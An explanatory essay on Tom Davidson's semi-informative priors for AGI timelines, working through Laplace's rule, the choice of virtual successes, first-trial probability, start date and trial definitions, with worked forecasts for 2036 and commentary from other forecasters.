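# Virtual successes in Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors for AGI timelines

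## From Laplace's rule to Davidson's four inputs

A semi-informative prior is a forecast based only on how long people have been trying to do something, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Tom Davidson used this method in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published the report in March 2021. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

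Davidson poses the question as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth summer workshop, which most people treat as the start of the field of AI. Each year they learn how much research and computation went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what this person should believe in 2021 about the chance of AGI by some later year. They can use general knowledge, but not information about what AI systems can do or AI researchers' own guesses about dates. General knowledge includes, for instance, that scientific fields have often reached ambitious goals, or that most experts think AGI is possible in principle.

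That leaves out evidence many people would consider the most important, as Davidson knew. Open Philanthropy wanted to approach the problem from several angles, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had a separate framework that drew heavily on the details of AI research. Davidson offers his answer as a starting point. A reader who arrives at 5% can then ask whether the other evidence should raise or lower that number. He presents the probabilities as degrees of belief rather than objective chances. Most are for AGI by the end of 2036, a date chosen to make them easier to compare with a 2016 estimate by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who put more than 10% on transformative AI within twenty years. Davidson gets his overall figure for 2036, about 8%, by mixing several versions of the method. The simplest version starts from Laplace's rule, which is about two centuries old.

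### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should assign to the sun rising tomorrow if all they knew about the universe was that it had risen on each of the n days so far. Using the fraction of days with a sunrise gives 100%, which is far too confident after only three days.

Laplace treated each day as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance p of a sunrise. He assumed that, before any sunrises were observed, every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Updating that belief by Bayes' theorem after n sunrises in a row gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the next one, which is 4/5 after three sunrises.

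Laplace's formula is the fraction of days on which the sun rose, after adding two imagined days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson calls the imagined days virtual observations, so Laplace's rule has one virtual success and one virtual failure.

For AGI the sunrise becomes a non-event. A trial is one unit of effort that might have produced AGI, in the simplest case a year of research, and a success is the arrival of AGI. Counting from 1956 to 2020 gives 64 trials, all of them failures. Add the two virtual observations and there is one success in 66, so the chance for the next year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. To get the chance by the end of 2036, multiply together the chances that each of the next sixteen years fails:

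65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

Each denominator cancels against the numerator that follows it. What remains is a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. (Davidson's report prints the last factor as 81/82, which is one year too many, but to one decimal place the product is 0.8 either way.)

### Two faults

Davidson rejects the 20% because Laplace's rule starts out too optimistic. In 1956, with no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. That was unreasonable even given what people knew in 1956, since very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. For the first ten years the rule gives 1 − (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11), which is 10/11, or 91%. The early optimism also affects later estimates, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the run of failures so far, even though the project's difficulty was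 already a reason for doubt before the first failure. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, still gives 82% for the first ten years.

In a comment on Davidson's forum post about *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Nuño Sempere asked whether a 50% chance of AGI within a year was really so absurd in 1956. He quoted the Dartmouth proposal, whose writers asked for ten men and two months and hoped for real progress on language, abstraction and self-improving machines. Davidson replied that he wasn't sure even they would have put 50% on AGI within a year and over 90% within a decade, and that they would have been wrong to. He had listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and the average milestone took more than fifty years, even though the list left out the many projects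 that failed. He granted that the founders' optimism was some reason for a higher starting probability, but not one as high as 50%. The proposal is also weaker evidence than Sempere's point needs, because its writers expected a significant advance on one or more of their problems, far short of solving all of them.

The other fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial. If a trial is two years of research instead of one, the first decade contains five trials, and the chance of AGI in that decade drops from 91% to 5/6, or 83%. If a trial is one month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance rises to 120/121, or 99%. Nothing about AI research has changed between these calculations, and there is no natural unit of time to use.

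Sempere thought this mattered less than it seemed, because the unit stops making a difference once some time has passed. Assuming that AGI would not arrive before 2028, he calculated the chance that it would arrive by the start of 2036 as 10.4% counting in years and 10.2% counting in days. The cancellation above works for any number of years, so after n failures Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of at least one success in the next m trials. The two figures are close because moving from years to days multiplies both n and m by 365, and once n is in the dozens the extra 1 barely changes the result.

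Davidson agreed, but noted that the unit stops mattering only after so much time that, according to the rule, AGI should almost certainly exist already. (The yearly version would have given a 64/65 chance, over 98%, that AGI had arrived by the end of 2020.) Forecasts for the early years still vary wildly depending on whether a trial is a day, a year or thirty years, and he took this as a sign that something is wrong with the rule in general. He traced the problem to the 50% chance of success that the first trial gets however long it is, which seems right. The late agreement between days and years shows that the 20% does not depend on the unit, but the 20% could still be too high.

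Davidson gives an everyday example of the same mistake. Setting m/(n + m + 1) equal to one half gives m = n + 1, so under Laplace's rule anything that has lasted n days has an even chance of lasting about n days more. Someone using this rule would guess that a new building that has stood for a month will stand for about another month. That guess is silly because we already know that most buildings last much longer.

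Issa Rice doesn't quite accept the example. In *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short entry in the online wiki Issawiki, Rice agrees that we should use what we know about other buildings, but argues that someone who had never seen a building could reasonably guess another month. The guess would be wrong, but with so little data every other method would go wrong too. Rice and Davidson are closer than they first appear, since both would use the evidence from other buildings. Rice defends the rule for someone with nothing to compare, whereas the person who went into isolation in 1956 had seen plenty of other research projects. Davidson accepts that the reasoning is roughly sound for something that has already lasted far longer than anyone expected, because by then the record outweighs whatever you assumed at the start.

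### Freeing the numbers

To repair Laplace's rule, Davidson keeps its method but changes the virtual observations. He represents them with a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each value of p is, from 0 to 1. Two numbers set the distribution's shape and can be read as counts of successes and failures. The average value of p is the number of successes divided by the total. When a real trial fails, you add one to the count of failures and get another beta distribution, so the calculation stays simple.

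Laplace's assumption that every value is equally likely is the beta distribution with counts of 1 and 1. The Jeffreys prior has counts of 1/2 and 1/2. The two counts can also differ. One virtual success and 299 virtual failures give a distribution concentrated near zero, with an average of 1/300, which is a much more sensible estimate for a single year of research. Davidson credits several statisticians and philosophers with the same generalization of Laplace's rule, and says that with one virtual success his framework is mathematically equivalent to a prior proposed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. As far as he knows, though, none of them treated the start date or the definition of a trial as adjustable.

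With those two included, the forecaster has four inputs to choose:

- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure. It expresses how hard the project looked at the outset. In Laplace's rule it is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The fewer there are, the faster it falls. Laplace's rule has one.
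- The start date, which Davidson calls the regime start-time, is the date from which failures count. It is usually 1956.
- The trial definition fixes how much effort makes up one trial.

Davidson uses three kinds of trial. A calendar-year trial is one year of sustained AI research. A researcher-year trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, so a fast-growing field has more trials in a year than a slow-growing one. A compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation yet used to develop an AI system.

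A choice of all four inputs is an update rule. The rule determines a forecast for every future year, though some trial definitions also require a projection of how quickly research or computation will grow. The forecast is semi-informative if the forecaster chose the inputs using common sense and comparisons with similar cases.

Like Laplace, Davidson assumes that p is the same on every trial. He says this is unrealistic because research builds on earlier research, but he argues that his results come from the choice of inputs and would not change much under a different model.

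### The next-trial probability

The formula behind all of this takes only a few lines. Start with v virtual successes. For these to make up a share 1/N of all the virtual observations, there must be vN observations in total, of which v(N − 1) are failures. Now add n real failures. The share of successes becomes

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

This is the next-trial probability, the current chance that the next trial succeeds, which Davidson writes as E(p). In the denominator, N represents your initial doubt and n/v represents the doubt added by the failures since.

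He illustrates the balance between them with a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. With v = 1, a traveller who began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day lowers the estimate to 1/(2 + 10), or 1/12. One who began at 1/50 lowers it only to 1/60, because someone who already expected dry days learns less from seeing them.

Forecasters with different histories can also end up making the same forecasts. Suppose, again with v = 1, that one person started at 1/10 and has watched ten trials fail, while another has just started at 1/20. Both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success. Their distributions over p are identical, so they will continue to agree as they see the same results, and after ten more failures both will give 1/30.

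For a forecast over several trials you need the chance that all of them fail, and with v = 1 this simplifies just as it did for Laplace. The next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Over m trials everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

chance that all m trials fail = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

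chance of success within m trials = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central case for calendar-year trials uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, which he takes from a comparison with other technologies and research problems. It keeps the 1956 start date and v = 1. With N = 300, n = 64 failures and m = 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule, with N = 2, gives 16/81, or 20%, and the entire difference comes from the first-trial probability.

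The estimates for the early years also look far more reasonable. Starting in 1956, the central case gives a 10/309 (about 3%) probability of AGI in the first decade, compared with 91% under Laplace's rule. For the whole period up to 2020, it gives 64/363, or about 18%. The absence of AGI in 2020 is therefore not very surprising, and it lowers the chance for a single year only from 1/300 to 1/364.

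The trouble with units also goes away if the forecaster chooses N and the trial together. Davidson suggests fixing the chance of success over a given period, such as 10% for the first twenty years of effort, and working back to N. With v = 1, that requires N = 181 for yearly trials and N = 2,161 for monthly trials, and both give 5.3% for the first ten years. In the central case, switching to months turns 299 virtual failures into 3,588, the 64 real failures into 768 and the sixteen years ahead into 192 months. The chance of success stays the same, because 192/4,548 equals 16/379. Laplace's rule can't make this adjustment because it always has one virtual failure, which represents a year of failed effort if trials are yearly but only a month if they are monthly.

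The cancellation works only when v = 1. For any other value, you have to multiply the yearly chances one at a time. Changing v also changes how much each failure counts. At v = 1/2, each failure counts double, so the same 64 years lower the central estimate for the next year from 1/300 to 1/428.

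## Choosing the number of virtual successes

The number of virtual successes, v, expresses how confident a forecaster is about the difficulty of AGI before anyone starts work on it. Suppose two forecasters both give the first year a 1/300 chance of producing AGI. One might be nearly sure that the yearly chance is close to 1/300, while the other might think AGI could turn out far easier or far harder than that, with 1/300 as the average. After fifty years of failure, the first forecaster would barely change their estimate, but the second would have good reason to suspect that AGI is one of the harder possibilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, likewise explains that more virtual successes mean less uncertainty about difficulty, and so a smaller change in the estimate after each failure.

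### Fifty years of failure

Davidson's main way of choosing v is to ask which reaction to failure looks reasonable. Suppose you start by giving AGI a 1/100 chance each year. Fifty years of research then fail, and after that fifty more. The formula 1/(N + n/v) gives these chances for the next year:

| Virtual successes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 failures | 1/600 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/125 | 1/105 |
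| After 100 failures | 1/1100 | 1/300 | 1/200 | 1/150 | 1/110 |

With v = 0.1, fifty failures cut the chance to a sixth of what it was. Davidson finds this drop much too large, because fifty failures in a row aren't surprising: they would happen about 60% of the time if the chance really were 1/100 every year. He thinks the drop with v = 10 is too small. A hundred failures in a row are somewhat surprising, with a probability of only about 37% at 1/100 a year, yet the estimate barely moves. Such a small change would make sense for someone who had seen lots of very similar projects and knew how hard they were, but nobody is in that position with AGI.

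In a footnote, Davidson explains the large drop at v = 0.1 by noting that the prior puts more of its weight close to 0 and close to 1, so failure rules out the easy cases and leaves only the very hard ones. This is broadly right, but with a starting chance of 1/100 the prior puts almost no weight close to 1. About half of the probability lies below a yearly chance of 1/16,000, while two thirds of the average comes from the 6% probability that the yearly chance is above 1/20. Fifty failures make chances that high very unlikely, so the average falls sharply.

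Davidson finds the changes most reasonable at v = 1, followed by v = 0.5, and he uses 0.5 to 1 as his range. He expects readers to differ somewhat but would be surprised if many wanted values far outside 0.5 to 2. The test relies on intuition, and it is better for ruling out extreme values than for choosing between nearby ones. For example, it's hard to say why the probability after fifty failures should be 1/150 rather than 1/125.

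One of Davidson's weaker arguments concerns the shape of the prior near zero. He thinks the yearly chance is more likely to fall below 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which requires v to be 1 or less. He doesn't find this argument very persuasive. With N = 300, the lower interval is only about 3% more likely than the upper one at v = 1, about two and a half times as likely at v = 0.5, and about a third as likely at v = 2.

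Setting v = 1 is also convenient. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there is a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a median wait of 299 years. With v = 0.5, the chance of success within N trials is about 42%, which is harder to reason with. Davidson suggests convenience only as a possible tiebreaker. The match with Carnap's c\* rule also holds only at v = 1. In that rule, the counterpart of the first-trial probability is "logical width", the fraction of possible cases in which a statement is true. For AGI, this would be the fraction of years of trying in which someone builds it.

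Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, made a more useful suggestion, which was to connect v to the comparison cases that a forecaster uses. If AGI clearly belongs with one group of projects that were all about equally hard, the forecaster can be confident about its difficulty, and v should be high. If AGI might belong with several groups, and difficulty varies both between and within them, v should be low. The second case looks much closer to AGI's situation.

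### How wide a range of difficulties?

This suggests a more direct test, which Davidson doesn't run but which follows from his assumptions. Instead of asking how far an estimate should move, you can ask how wide a range of difficulties each v implies. His beta distribution has counts of v and v(N − 1). When the yearly chances are small, it is very close to a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, with shape v and mean 1/N. The ratio between the top and bottom of its middle 90% depends only on v. For N = 300 the ranges are roughly these:

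| Virtual successes | Middle 90% of the yearly chance | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/550 to 1/190 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/1,700 to 1/130 | 13 |
| 1 | 1/5,800 to 1/100 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1/76,000 to 1/78 | 1,000 |

Choosing v = 10 implies that someone in 1956 could have known the difficulty of AGI to within a factor of three. That is very hard to defend, since the founders of the field hoped for real progress in two months. At v = 0.1 the factor is around ten trillion, which is no easier to defend as a description of what anyone believed.

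The values in between are closer. The top of the range hardly moves as v falls from 2 to 0.5, while the bottom drops from 1/1,700 to 1/76,000. Choosing a small v therefore mostly gives more weight to the possibility that AGI is very hard. Someone who picks 0.5 should be willing to accept a one-in-twenty chance that a year of research has less than a 1/76,000 chance of success. That might be reasonable, but Davidson also assigns a separate probability to AGI being impossible, and the two allowances overlap. On this test, v = 1 looks reasonable and v = 2 about as good, although 2 lies outside his preferred range.

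Failures never change v, so they lower the whole range of plausible chances without changing the ratio between its top and bottom. With v = 1, the top of the range is still about 58 times the bottom after 64 failures, or after 6,400.

The gamma distribution also gives a simple formula for the waiting time. If you knew that the yearly chance was r, the probability of waiting more than t years would be about e^(−rt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives

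chance of waiting more than t years ≈ (1 + t/(vN))^(−v)

Statisticians call this a Lomax distribution. Davidson's framework becomes a Lomax when you divide the years finely enough, although he lists it among the distributions he doesn't think the framework can approximate. With one virtual failure, as in Laplace's rule, the framework gives exactly the Yule–Simon distribution, which is also on his list.

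The formula saves a lot of multiplication when v isn't 1. After n failures, the chance of success within m more trials is about

1 − ((vN + n)/(vN + n + m))^v

With N = 300, v = 0.5, 64 failures and 16 years remaining, the approximation gives 1 − √(214/230), or 3.5%. Davidson's figure, from the exact product, is 3.6%.

### Why count only the successes?

A forecaster could instead fix the total number of virtual observations, counting both successes and failures. Davidson works through an example with 20. Someone whose initial estimate is 1/2 then has ten virtual successes, and twenty observed failures lower the estimate to 1/4. Davidson regards this prior as highly resistant to evidence. Someone who starts at 1/500 with the same 20 virtual observations has only 0.04 of a virtual success. Ten observed failures lower the estimate to 1/750, and twenty lower it to 1/1000. (The report prints 1/100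 here, which would mean the failures had raised the estimate.) Twenty failures are what you'd expect at 1/500, so they shouldn't halve the estimate. If the same person has ten virtual successes instead, twenty failures only lower the estimate to 1/502, which the report misprints as 1/503.

An estimate that starts at 1/N halves after vN failures, where v is the number of virtual successes and vN is the total number of virtual observations. If the total is fixed, a given run of failures reduces the estimate by the same proportion however likely the failures were. With a total of 20, for example, twenty failures halve the estimate whether it starts at 1/2 or 1/500. If v is fixed instead, the number of failures needed to halve the estimate grows with N. At v = 1, an estimate that starts at 1/2 halves after two failures, and one that starts at 1/500 halves after 500. Fixing v is much closer to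 how people treat evidence, since a failure should matter more if you expected success.

Using virtual successes also keeps the two inputs, N and v, separate in the formula. In N + n/v, changing N doesn't affect n/v, the term that comes from failures. If the formula uses total observations o instead of v, it becomes N + Nn/o, and N affects both terms.

### Very long waits

The choice of v most affects the chance that AGI takes an extremely long time. With N = 300, Davidson gives a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000 years of effort if v = 1, and 12% if v = 0.5. At v = 0.5, there is a 1.1% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years. (The last four entries in his table's column for v = 1 are ten times too small. For instance, he gives a 0.02% chance of more than 150,000 years, which should be 0.2%.) He says he has no strong intuitions about probabilities over such long periods, and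 finds both columns broadly acceptable.

For any v of 1 or less, the average wait is infinite, though the median is only 299 years for v = 1 and about 450 years for v = 0.5. At v = 1, a wait ten times as long is only about ten times less likely, so longer waits keep adding to the average without limit. At v = 2, the average is about 600 years. Anyone who uses Davidson's preferred range has to report medians, because the average is uninformative.

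After Y failed years, the median further wait is about (2^(1/v) − 1)(vN + Y). Once Y is much larger than N, this is about Y for v = 1 and 3Y for v = 0.5. Davidson writes that with v = 0.5 you should expect something that has lasted Y years to last about another 2Y. The chance of success in the next year is by then close to 1/(2Y), and his figure is its reciprocal. That would be the average wait if the chance stayed constant, but the chance falls as failures accumulate, and the probability of success within the next 2Y years is only 42%. At v = 1 both calculations give about Y, so they are easy to confuse.

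As the number of virtual successes, v, grows, the waiting time approaches a geometric distribution, which describes repeated trials with a known and fixed chance of success, like rolls of a die. In this limit, failures have no effect on the estimate. Someone who began with a 1/300 chance per year would still give the same estimate after 10,000 years without AGI, and Davidson rejects very high values of v for this reason.

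The other limit applies after many failures, when n/v is much larger than N. The starting estimate then hardly matters, and the remaining wait approximately follows a Pareto distribution (a power law). Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success before the elapsed time doubles is the same however much time has passed. Davidson showed this match by simulation but didn't prove it. The Lomax formula provides the proof for finely divided trials, because vN becomes negligible next to n when n is large.

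*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) proposed a Pareto distribution and gave Laplace's rule as one reason. According to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Mennen wanted to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much progress remains, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compared this moment to an airplane starting to taxi to the runway, some time before takeoff.

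Davidson thinks the Pareto pattern is reasonable late in a project but not near its start. It would give the same chance of success in the next year after one failed year as in the next thirty years after thirty failed ones. Like Laplace's rule, it wrongly ignores how hard the project looked beforehand. The Lomax distribution avoids this mistake by behaving like a Pareto distribution that starts with vN failed years already counted. In the central case vN is 300 years, so after 64 real failed years the forecast is still far from the Pareto limit.

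Lowering v makes the probability of success in each successive year, as seen from the start date, fall faster at first and more slowly later on. Changing v alone therefore can't make it fall slowly throughout. Davidson notes that the probabilities must add up to 1, so you can freely choose two of the starting probability, the early rate of decline and the late rate of decline, but not all three. He prefers to choose the first two. If you average several update rules, the one with the fewest virtual successes eventually determines how fast the combined forecast falls.

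### How much the choice changes the forecast

For calendar-year trials, the effect on the chance of AGI by 2036 is modest within the preferred range. Davidson calculates these values with a 1956 start date and failures up to 2020:

| N | v = 0.1 | v = 0.25 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
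| 1000 | 0.93% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

At N = 300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast by 0.6 percentage points. At N = 1000 it barely changes the forecast, because someone who expected a very long wait learns little from 64 failures with either value of v. Setting v too low can also distort the forecast more than setting it too high. Raising v without limit only raises the central forecast to 5.2%, the geometric value, while lowering v toward zero takes the forecast to zero.

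Davidson argues that the table may overstate the effect, since a forecaster who changes v would probably change N too. Suppose you chose N because you thought AGI had about a 50% chance in its first hundred years. With v = 1, that gives N = 100 and a forecast of 8.9%. If you switch to v = 0.5 and keep N = 100, the hundred-year chance drops to 43%, so you need a smaller N to bring it back to about 50%. Davidson uses N = 50, which gives a forecast of 8.0%, compared with 6.4% if N stays at 100.

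Lowering N is the right adjustment, but N = 50 is too low because it gives a hundred-year chance of 56%. An N of about 68 restores the chance to 50% and gives a forecast of 7.3%. Refitting N thus undoes about a third of the fall in the forecast, compared with the almost two thirds that Davidson's numbers suggest. In the central case, keeping the hundred-year chance at 25% requires lowering N from 300 to about 258, and the forecast goes from 4.2% to 3.9%.

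Longer forecasts are more sensitive to the number of virtual successes, v. With N = 100, reducing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

The choice also matters more when trials measure research or computation, since both have grown fast enough to pack more failures into the same 64 years. On Davidson's central assumptions about researcher-years, the period from 1956 to 2020 counts for about as much as 160 years in a field growing at a typical rate. He reran his estimates for 2036 with v = 0.5, keeping the early start date:

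| Trial definition | Virtual successes | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-year | 1 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 15% |
| Researcher-year | 0.5 | 2.1% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Compute | 1 | 1.6% | 12% | 22% |
| Compute | 0.5 | 1.5% | 9.2% | 13% |

Reducing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the high estimates the most, because they combine a high first-trial probability with many failures. The two values give clearly different answers in these cases, but the intuitions about fifty failed years are too imprecise to settle which is right. A later start date shrinks the gap by removing most of the failures. When Davidson gives a later start date half the weight, the high compute estimate falls only from 25% to 22%.

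## Choosing the first-trial probability, the trial and the start date

The first-trial probability, 1/N, affects the forecast more than any other input. With v = 1, raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. Over the same range, raising v from 0.5 to 1 adds at most 2.5 percentage points. The first-trial probability is also hard to choose directly, because hardly anyone has an opinion on whether the first year of AI research had a 1/300 or a 1/500 chance of producing AGI.

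### From a long-run chance to N

It's easier to judge a longer period. Suppose you think the field had a chance C of success within its first m trials. With v = 1, that chance is m/(N + m − 1), and solving for N gives

N − 1 = m(1 − C)/C

A 25% chance in 100 years gives N − 1 = 100 × 0.75/0.25 = 300, so the first-trial probability is about 1/300. A 50% chance in 50 years gives about 1/50, and a 3% chance in 100 years gives a little less than 1/3000.

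The forecaster chooses N by making a judgment about a long period, and never has to imagine a first trial. This helps with the objection that a "first trial" has no sensible probability. The earliest attempts at an invention usually have almost no chance, and it may not be clear which attempt came first.

The objection still counts against the forecasts for the early years, since the framework treats the first year as the most likely one for AGI to arrive. Davidson suggests that someone who thinks AGI was out of reach for the first ten years could start counting in 1966. With N = 300, that changes the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits that the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping in 1966.

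### Four comparisons

Davidson draws on four groups of similar cases and finds the most relevant to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists past successes. Physicists knew nothing of the electron in 1895 and had completed the standard model of particle physics by 1970. Chemists took from 1789 to 1871 to get from Lavoisier's definition of an element to Mendeleev's periodic table. The atomic bomb took only 15 years from 1930, when nobody knew about the strong nuclear force. Steam engines took from 1712 to 1860 to provide 80% of power in the United States. Davidson counts eleven examples, which took a median of 75 years and a mean of 78.

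Taken at face value, these times suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. The supplement uses 1/50 as an optimistic estimate and 1/300 as a conservative one. The conservative estimate allows for AGI being an unusually ambitious goal, the possibility that it will consist of thousands of specialized systems, and the failed projects missing from the list. The supplement recommends a lower bound of 1/3000, and probably 1/1000, because it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of reaching a central goal in a century.

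The missing failures are the biggest problem, since a list of successes shows how long success takes but not how often it happens. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within 75 years is 20%. About half the listed successes took 75 years or less, so 1/300 fits if around 40% of comparable projects eventually succeed. That seems plausible, but nobody has counted the failures. The examples also fit the description only loosely. Nobody in 1895 was trying to build the standard model, and the entry for solar panels ends in 2017 only because they then supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity.

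Another check is to apply the same method to all the transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If the method gives each of them a good chance, it may predict implausibly many breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that there are ten such technologies and that the expected number to arrive in the next ten years is below 0.5, and concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If the expected number is below 0.25, the limit becomes 1/300.

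Half a success spread over ten technologies and ten years is a chance of 1/200 per technology per year, given the failures that have already happened. With v = 1, a technology that started at 1/100 reaches 1/200 after a hundred failed years. With AGI's 64 failures instead, the limits on the first-trial probability would be about 1/136 and 1/336. Davidson considers the comparison highly relevant in principle but gives very little weight to its exact numbers.

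Davidson also looks at how often any technology has transformed work and society. AGI would be one such technology, so its chance of arriving in a given year can't exceed the chance that any transformative technology arrives. He assumes that history contains two such developments and that the yearly chance of another is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives an upper limit of 1/130 for AGI. This quantifies the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. But the limit rests on two events, and Davidson says there may be no real examples of impact comparable to AGI's.

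Mathematical conjectures provide the best data. The research group AI Impacts studied notable conjectures that it had not explicitly selected for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson gives this comparison the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He combines the four informally and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a preference for the higher end and a best guess of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". With v = 1 and a 1956 start, the choices work out as follows:

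| First-trial probability | Chance in first 30 years | Chance in first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 38% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 9% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |

Tripling the first-trial probability almost triples the forecast near the bottom of the table. The effect is weaker near the top, because 64 failures are stronger evidence against a high first-trial probability.

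Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.33%. Epoch AI's visual guide mistakenly gives it as 4%, which is his forecast for AGI by 2036. A value of 4% would have meant even odds of AGI by 1980, and would give a forecast of 15% for 2036.

### Objections to the range

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. His comparison classes are also too vague to separate AGI from a slightly easier or harder goal. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and the time between the conception of a technology and its realization. They also proposed "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, soothsaying, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Only flying to the moon has been achieved, after people had wished for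 it for thousands of years, so this class would suggest a much lower value. But it's a poor match for AGI, because most experts consider AGI feasible and a research field is working on it.

In comments on the forum post, Nuño Sempere argued instead for a higher first-trial probability. He cited the optimism before Dartmouth, which Davidson accepted as some reason for a higher value. He also suspected double counting, because we may call AGI "highly ambitious" only after seeing 65 years of work fail to produce it, and the framework then lowers the probability again for those failures. Davidson replied that the description would have been fair in 1956, because AGI would automate nearly all labor, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too conservative.

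If someone with v = 1 had unknowingly counted all 64 failures when choosing N = 300, correcting this error would lower N to 236 and raise the forecast from 4.2% to 5.1%. Hindsight therefore matters little for the central estimate, N = 300. It matters a good deal for the high estimate, N = 100, where the same correction would raise the forecast from 8.9% to 14%.

### Changing the size of a trial

Switching the central case from one-year to one-month trials raises N from 300 to 3,589 but leaves the forecast at 4.2%. The number of virtual successes also stays the same, because it describes uncertainty about AGI's difficulty, which doesn't depend on trial length. Davidson relies on this when he calculates with much smaller trials than he describes, such as a 0.01% increase in research instead of 1%.

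Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, remove the dependence on units in another way. In their example, two seismologists have seen no earthquakes for ten years and want the chance of another quiet decade. Laplace's rule gives 2/3 if a trial is a decade and 11/21 if it is a year, and the answer approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil instead assume that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and choose a prior over that rate that is the same in every unit of time. After S successes in a fixed period of T years, they recommend this formula:

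chance of no success in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

When there have been no successes, the paper's prior alone gives no usable answer. The paper therefore takes the limit of Laplace's rule for ever shorter trials, which amounts to adding one virtual success. After a time T without success, the chance of no success in a further time t is then (1 + t/T)^(−1).

For AGI, T = 64 and t = 16, so the chance of failure is 1/1.25, or 80%. The forecast is 20%, the same as under Laplace's rule, so fixing the units does not reduce the excessive optimism. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. With v = 1 and very short trials, Davidson's central case gives nearly the same formula, but with the 300 imagined years of failure added to T.

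### Counting research instead of years

Calendar-year trials give 1957 as much weight as 2019, although far more people were working on AI in 2019. Davidson rejects the alternative of making every researcher-year a trial. With those trials, if the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage, each year contains a fixed share of all the trials so far, and the forecaster never becomes more pessimistic. At 11% growth and v = 1, the yearly chance of AGI would settle at about 10% and stay there even after a thousand years of failure.

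His researcher-year trial is therefore a 1% increase in the total so far. This suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required, since going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts as much as going from a million to two million. It also follows from a model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers, the model says

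dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ is positive if past progress makes further progress easier and negative if it makes it harder. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time gives A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) = δR, where R is the total number of researcher-years. So A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), and each 1% increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% when φ = 0.5.

The derivation assumes that φ is below 1. Jones argued that it is, since the number of researchers grew exponentially during the 20th century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The derivation also assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson admits that this second assumption isn't trivial, since one could assume the same of each absolute increase instead. He finds the percentage version more natural because impressive breakthroughs don't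 seem to become more common with each further 1% of progress.

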